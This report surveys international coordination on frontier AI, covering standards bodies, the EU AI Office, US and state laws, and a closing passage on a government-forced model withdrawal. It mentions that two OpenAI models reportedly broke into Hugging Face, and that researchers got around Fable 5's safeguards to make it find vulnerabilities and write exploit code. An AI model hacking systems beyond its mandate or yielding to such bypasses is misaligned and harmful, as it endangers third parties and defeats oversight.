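# International coordination on frontier AI: what standards bodies, regulators and forums each do, and what none of them covers

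## What needs coordinating across borders, and what kinds of body exist?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer with little supervision. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. International coordination on frontier AI is what governments, companies and expert bodies in different countries do together to manage the risks of these models. They agree on technical standards, test models, exchange warnings and, in a few cases, make law.

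Only a few companies work at the frontier, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power and money. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, they are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and DeepSeek is Chinese. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that shows AI investment is similarly concentrated, with $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined.

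Most other countries use these models but have no say in how developers train them. In a note presented in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others warn that countries unable to build frontier models will have to choose between dependence and weakness. Their governments can regulate what happens on their own territory, but the decisions that matter most, on what to train, how to test it and when to release it, are usually made elsewhere.

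### Why national oversight falls short

An AI model can cause harm well outside the country where its developer is based. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. Governments hardly disagreed about the harm, since images of child sexual abuse have no legal protection anywhere, but the response was weak because none of these measures had any force abroad.

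Developers can also choose where to offer a product and in what form. xAI stopped Grok from making the images in places where the law forbade them, so national law worked, but only within each country's borders. A developer can also keep a product out of a country altogether. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that companies may be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules, because of the cost of compliance or the fear of misuse and theft. A mid-sized country that demanded six months of testing that no other country required might go without a model its neighbours used, or see a developer move its staff and computers elsewhere.

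Fear of losing a race can also discourage governments from regulating AI strictly. According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on the most general models during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across the Union. A government may well prefer strict rules for everyone and still refuse to adopt them first. Chatham House concludes that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global governance. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the joint statements that governments signed in the autumn of 2026, although neither country had signed the September statement when it was published.

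The last difficulty is duplicated work. A British government laboratory might find that a new model can help a novice break into computer networks, but a regulator in another country may never see the result, or may have no legal basis for relying on it. The developer then repeats much the same test, or the finding goes unused. Other industries usually deal with this through mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests or certificates. Kerry and colleagues want the government institutes that test AI to recognise each other's work in this way.

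### Seven functions of coordination

Ho and colleagues drew up a list of eight functions that international bodies might perform. Half of them concern research and the spread of technology, and these include building frontier models jointly and giving poorer countries access to them. For oversight alone, a list of seven is more useful:

- Shared science gives governments a common account of what models can do and how they might cause harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, is the best-known attempt.
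- Standards are published documents, agreed by a recognised body, on how to do, measure or manage something, for example how a developer should assess the risks of a model before release.
- Evaluation means structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- Licensing and enforcement put a public authority in a position to decide whether a developer may release a model, and to order changes or impose fines when a developer breaks the rules.
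- Incident reporting obliges or invites developers to notify an authority when a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it may miss future incidents.
- Emergency response is what authorities do together in the hours and days after something goes wrong. Just Security proposes a standing network of national institutes, China's included, with a binding commitment to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours.
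- Verification means checking that a state or company does what it has agreed to do, by means that do not rely on its word. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for nuclear material.

Evaluation tests what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, while verification checks whether a developer that promised not to release such a model has kept the promise. Verification is harder between rivals because it may require outsiders to inspect things a state wants to keep secret. Chatham House believes China cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

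Several of the functions also depend on one another. Many proposals rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which extra safeguards or duties begin. Somebody has to define the threshold in a standard, somebody has to test whether a model has crossed it, and an authority has to act on the result. If two countries measure the same ability differently, a model can cross the threshold in one and stay below it in the other.

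### Five kinds of body

Standards organisations write and publish standards. National standards bodies send them experts, many of them from industry. The main international committee on AI, known as SC 42, had members from 59 countries in early 2025. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

Regulators are public authorities with legal powers over companies that do business in their territory. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information from frontier developers and has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

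Intergovernmental forums, such as the G7 and the G20, bring together heads of government, ministers and the diplomats who prepare their meetings. They can agree on texts and ask other organisations to carry them out, but cannot enforce anything themselves.

Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies whose scientists and engineers evaluate frontier models. They rely largely on access that developers grant voluntarily, and they share their findings.

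Financial-stability bodies bring together finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. The G20 created the best known, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. The FSB can issue warnings and recommendations, and its members then act at home under their own laws.

No single authority directs these bodies, and their mandates partly overlap, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. They also have modest resources compared with the companies. Chatham House notes that the British government committed £100 million over two years when it founded its institute in 2023, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion. The comparison is crude, since most of that money buys data centres and a testing institute does not need to match it. It is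 more telling that public agencies cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry's expertise and mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models on their own.

### Soft law and binding rules

These bodies produce either soft law or binding rules. Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that states or companies accept without a legal duty to follow them. Binding rules are duties that a court or public authority can enforce. The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, adopted in late 2023, is soft law. The EU's AI Act is binding on companies. A treaty such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, and those states must then pass or apply their own laws before it affects companies.

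Soft law can be agreed quickly, and it can draw in parties that would refuse a legal obligation. It can also build up over time. Kerry and colleagues trace how voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading developers became the basis for the Hiroshima code, for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then developed a system of company reports. But soft law doesn't bind companies that stay out of it. In the Grok case, xAI had not joined the White House commitments, and it restricted its product where the law compelled it to.

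The wording of a text does not reliably show its legal force. In September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 20 countries, with the President of the European Commission, signed a statement asking companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), obliges no company to test anything. Voluntary documents can also carry some legal weight. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the code describes how to meet obligations that the AI Act imposes on them anyway.

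### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Two of the five kinds of body use the phrase "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it. In the AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, arising from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act attaches extra duties to models that carry this risk. The "system" here is roughly society and the European market.

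Financial authorities have used the phrase for much longer, to mean the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system, whether or not AI caused it, spreads and disrupts the whole. For example, the failure of one bank can set off a run on others. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine market confidence across the system (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

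A model that finds and exploits a flaw in software that hundreds of banks rely on would be a systemic risk in both senses. A model that helps a terrorist group design a pathogen would be a systemic risk in the EU sense, even if banks were unaffected. A collapse in AI companies' share prices could be one in the financial sense, even if no model had done anything dangerous.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

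- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, China among them, and the EU agree a declaration on AI safety.
- 21–22 May 2024: A second summit, in Seoul, produces a declaration that China does not join.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 22 September 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a scientific panel on AI.
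- November 2024: Governments launch an international network of AI safety institutes.
- 10–11 February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit, with an agenda much broader than safety.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urges governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026.
- 16–20 February 2026: New Delhi hosts the AI Impact Summit.
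- 21 July 2026: OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models hacked another company makes the news, as in The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026).
- August 2026: The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers.
- 31 August 2026: The FSB publishes its warning to the G20 about frontier AI.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for control of frontier AI.
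- 14 October 2026: Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies pledge in Paris to test models and share incident warnings, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.
- December 2026: G20 leaders prepare to meet in Miami, ahead of a British presidency whose prime minister wants a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes.

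## How do standards bodies write AI standards, and when must anyone follow them?

Committees of experts write most AI standards, and the experts' employers pay for their time. The experts argue over a draft until nobody maintains a serious objection, and the standards body then publishes the result. Whether anyone has to follow it depends on laws and contracts that the committee does not control. The difficulty for frontier AI is that committees take years to agree, and most of their standards so far concern AI in general.

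### Who writes them

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are private organisations that unite national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, was set up in 2017. According to ISO, the American standards institute ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, reports that 45 countries participate in SC 42. The other members only observe.

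The main bodies differ in who belongs to them and who decides:

| Body | Members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Participating countries, one vote each |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency | Governments, with companies and universities as further participants | Governments have the last word |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual engineers and companies | Members who join the ballot on a given standard |
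| CEN and CENELEC, through their committee JTC 21 | European national standards bodies, including Britain's | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries in the formal vote |
| NIST, a US government agency | None | The agency itself, after public comment |

ITU has tried to gain influence in AI through expert groups and an annual summit. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites critics who find ITU's procedures lax and some of its proposals politically motivated, and notes that several large American companies have left. ITU's AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in telecommunication networks. IEEE's work is more relevant to frontier AI, as it includes a project on criteria for evaluating large language models, but its participants are disproportionately American.

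CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in 2021, and its main task is now to write the standards that support the EU's AI Act. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

Unlike the formal standards bodies, NIST publishes its documents without a vote. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, but American companies rely on it heavily because the United States has no general federal law on AI, as White (2026) reports from a conference of standards experts in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment and then passes to the formal committees.

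### From proposal to publication

In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. According to Indiplomacy (2026), the proposal was on the agenda of an SC 42 meeting in Singapore that brought together more than 250 experts. A project of this kind normally goes through six stages:

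1. National bodies vote for about three months on whether to start. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and several countries must offer experts to do the work.
2. A working group writes a first draft, which often takes six months to a year.
3. The committee's member countries comment on the draft for two to four months. If they disagree widely, the working group rewrites it and they comment again.
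4. All national members of ISO and IEC, including those outside the committee, can vote on the revised draft. Translation takes about two months and the vote another three.
5. A final yes-or-no vote takes two months. ISO can skip it if the draft needs no technical changes.
6. ISO edits and publishes the text, usually within a couple of months.

The votes, comment periods and translation alone take about a year, even if nobody objects. ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months for a whole project. If members approved Singapore's proposal in summer 2026, the standard would come out between early 2028 and summer 2029.

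Standards projects also run late. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the deadline for a planned taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities by nine months, to April 2027, over Britain's objection.

Frontier developers release models faster than standards bodies write standards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and a working group often needs longer than that to write its first draft. A detailed test for dangerous capabilities could therefore be obsolete before it is published. After publication, ISO typically revises a standard only every five years, although a committee can start earlier.

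ISO and IEC have faster procedures, under which an outside organisation can submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. Some of their interviewees also saw a drawback to wider participation, complaining that newcomers, unable to attend regularly, reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed.

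They propose that ISO and IEC standardise well-understood matters, such as how a company organises its risk management, while faster organisations, including the government testing institutes, write the detailed test methods. That seems right for the tests, which become outdated quickly. A rule on who must approve a release, or what a developer must record beforehand, could last much longer. The plan needs close links between the two groups, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between standards bodies and testing institutes were weak.

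### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The best-known AI standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. To meet the standard, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It can then hire an outside certification body to check that it does this. Anthropic is among the companies that have adopted the standard.

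The certificate covers the organisation. The auditor doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the standard sets no level of capability at which a company must stop. A developer could follow its own procedures, decide that a serious risk was acceptable, release the model and keep its certificate.

There is still a reasonable case for certifying organisations. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that developers change their models so often that a certificate for one version might lose its value within weeks. A sound procedure at least carries over to the next version, but it cannot provide a measurement. Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, said at the conference White covered that standards describe good practice but "don't tell you how to measure good".

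The European Commission ruled that 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

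### How a voluntary standard gains force

The EU's presumption of conformity is the strongest way to give a standard legal effect. The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers a particular legal duty. It then checks whether the finished text reflects the law, its requirements are clear and its tests are reproducible. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to have met the duty unless an authority shows otherwise. Companies may still comply in another way, but few will want to, because they would have to show for themselves that they have met the duty.

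Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that these standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to them, although standards bodies usually sell their texts. The Commission argues that both rulings apply to a standard only once the Commission has cited it, so drafts and minutes can remain confidential. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it. If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so.

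The EU's harmonised standards currently don't apply to most frontier developers, because the Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure, and not the general-purpose models they are built on. Developers of those models can follow the EU's code of practice instead. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model would use the harmonised standards, but the model's developer would not have to.

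Buyers can make a standard compulsory in practice for their suppliers without any legislation. A ministry or a bank, for example, can refuse to buy from a supplier that has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In other industries, a few dominant buyers have spread standards through whole supply chains this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because frontier developers sell to customers in every sector and no single buyer has much leverage over them. There are also no public data on which companies have adopted which standards. A certificate may also have little value abroad. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes potentially incompatible certification schemes with no mutual recognition agreements between them.

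A legislature can also cite a standard directly and require compliance with it. Lawmakers then don't have to write the technical detail themselves, but they depend on a committee they don't control, and a law that cites one edition may keep it in force after experts have replaced it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is looser. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their published safety frameworks, which presupposes that suitable standards exist.

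The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade puts pressure on governments rather than companies. Countries are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where they exist. If a country insisted on its own test for an imported AI product despite a suitable ISO standard, an exporting country could challenge the rule. But Article 2.4 of the agreement makes an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and the Commission rejected 42001 for reasons of this kind. The agreement also applies only to goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet may well count as a service. For frontier risks, the agreement matters little as long as there are hardly any international standards for governments to depart from.

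### Europe's late standards

The AI Act's harmonised standards are far behind schedule, as a document from the Council of the EU shows. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025. In that month, CEN-CENELEC said the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month companies were due to start complying with the duties for high-risk systems.

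Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to a complex set of documents, standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international standards did not cover. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies also pressed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management, and the dispute held up the start of that work by more than a year. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it still found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

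National bodies normally comment on a draft standard in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC made an exception. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that received a positive enquiry result could be published without the vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. This saves months, but companies may have to work with a text whose known faults the committee has not yet corrected.

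The EU also postponed duties that Parliament and governments had already adopted, largely because private committees were late in finishing the standards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models did not depend on these standards.

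The first harmonised European standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which JTC 21 wrote instead of adopting 42001. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard took effect a year and a half after the original deadline for the whole set, which also includes risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

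### Standards for frontier risks

Very little of this work deals with dangers specific to frontier models. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and on AI in general. SC 42 has since begun work on generative AI, but its published standards on vocabulary, risk management and bias apply equally to spam filters and frontier models.

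A US project to write a standard specifically for frontier AI began in June 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites experts to join the project, INCITS 594202x, run under INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards. The project will write a framework for managing "unique risks from frontier AI", such as advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is meant to cover every stage of risk management. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, supports the project. The framework will be an American standard unless ANSI or another national body takes it to ISO and IEC.

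Within SC 42, Singapore's 42119-8 comes closest to covering tests for dangerous capabilities. A common method for benchmarks and red teaming would help testing institutes compare results from two laboratories. It would not settle where the capability threshold should lie, which is a political judgement about acceptable risk.

Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, has received less attention. ANSI's announcement does not list it, although the chair of the INCITS committee mentions "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" there. Faveri and colleagues found in 2025 that existing standards lacked adequate rules even for simpler questions about AI agents, such as how a person delegates authority to an agent and how the agent proves whom it is acting for.

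Standards cover model security better, mostly through older work. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation manages information security, and a developer can apply it to protecting model weights. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025. A baseline is useful against ordinary criminals, but it doesn't cover how a frontier developer can withstand a foreign intelligence service trying to steal its best model.

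The 2024 paper on safety institutes suggests that different groups of countries should write different standards. Governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety could agree on thresholds among themselves, since they have similar values and tolerance for risk. A group that included the United States and China could start with plans for responding to incidents. SC 42's broad membership gives its standards the most legitimacy, but the paper rates the committee low on speed and technical expertise. That looks like a fair description of the trade-off, though thresholds agreed without China would not cover Chinese frontier developers.

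### Who sits on the committees

Critics argue that large technology companies dominate this work and so write their own rules. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the group. Two of the 89 members of the British committee that feeds into JTC 21 came from civil society.

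A multinational can also join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One expert told the group about a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, and all turned out to have the same manager. This matters most in SC 42, where each country has one vote and a company with staff in a dozen national committees can influence a dozen votes. Any interested group could in theory do the same, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large companies pay to work on standards full time with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours a week.

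The European Commission disputes the numbers, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Neither count is very reliable. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn probably include more consultants than civil servants, which would inflate the campaigners' figure. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. Headcounts may not be the best measure anyway, since an official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

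The Commission's main defence is that turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes the expertise of companies that build AI systems, and that companies will also have to use the result. If the Commission applied the conflict-of-interest rules it has for its own expert groups, every provider of AI systems would be excluded. It also points out that an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and that the EU pays for consumer, trade-union and environmental groups to take part. These groups have no vote, however. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, including those for AI.

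Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures. More openness seems a reasonable minimum for documents that become part of EU law.

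The argument from expertise is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei have decades of experience in standards committees, but according to Roberts and Ziosi, several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. They had no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, because their models work without a common standard. The people who know most about testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities were therefore mostly outside the committees, in the companies' own safety teams, industry associations and government institutes. If the Frontier Model Forum's members participate actively in the INCITS project, they will bring some of the missing knowledge, and the complaint that companies write their own rules will apply to them too.

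## Which regulators can give a frontier developer binding orders?

Very few public authorities have legal power over frontier developers, which matters because a standard usually binds a developer only through a law or a contract. The EU's AI Office can demand information about a model and, as a last resort, order it withdrawn from the European market. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but in June 2026 its government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. China and South Korea have their own AI rules, while Britain has no law written for frontier AI.

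| Jurisdiction | Authority | What triggers a duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | Offering a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US, federal | Commerce Department | A letter telling a company that it needs an export licence | $1 million and 20 years in prison per criminal violation |
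| California | Attorney General | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to companies with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Attorney General, with a new office in the financial regulator | Much the same as in California, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service, and up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
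| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | More than 10^26 training operations, together with other criteria | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| UK | None for frontier AI as such | None | None |

The "operations" are the calculations that computers perform while training a model. Legislators use the total as a rough sign of a model's ability because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model. But as training methods improve, a company can reach the same ability with far fewer operations and so stay below the threshold.

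### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as the Greek copyright body OPI explains. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

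The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer must test it, including by red teaming, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

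The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The July 2025 code of practice fills in some of the detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, though the AI Office can question that limit, and they send the office a report on each model.

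The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show their compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

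The AI Office could not punish breaches of the rules on models for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it can. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The most drastic power is to take a model off the market. When a journalist asked on 11 September about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

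The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their testing and risk management. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative", but the requests suggest that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

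The EU AI Office's capacity is a bigger problem than its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of models by 2030. The office also has to find out when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from "a company blog post" that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him and describes the channels the Commission has opened for complaints from the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. These channels should help, though an employee in San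 Francisco may not think to use them.

The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, did not change the duties on models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on the amendment, lists 11 changes, including two new prohibitions, and finds that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. For frontier developers, the main change is who supervises their products. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model inside it. If another company builds a recruitment tool on that model, a national authority supervises the tool. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that some exceptions to the AI Office's role also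 stay with national authorities.

Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. More importantly, the Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so most of these duties may not apply to a dangerous model that a developer keeps in its own laboratory.

### The United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency runs classified tests and decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. Under one clause, the section that creates the scheme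 does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. The order is also largely about cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might not meet the definition.

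California and New York have binding laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's emergency services about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Neither state requires approval before release, and a $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Both laws are probably more useful for the information they bring out, because the attorney general can prosecute a company that publishes a false account of its safety work.

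The federal government wants to replace such laws. In a late 2025 executive order, Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws that could be challenged in court. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected California's legislation to be among the most likely targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

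### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the White House issued its voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department showed that it also had compulsory powers. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

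Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After the government heard about their report, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June that required it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

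In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if other developers had to meet the same standard. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

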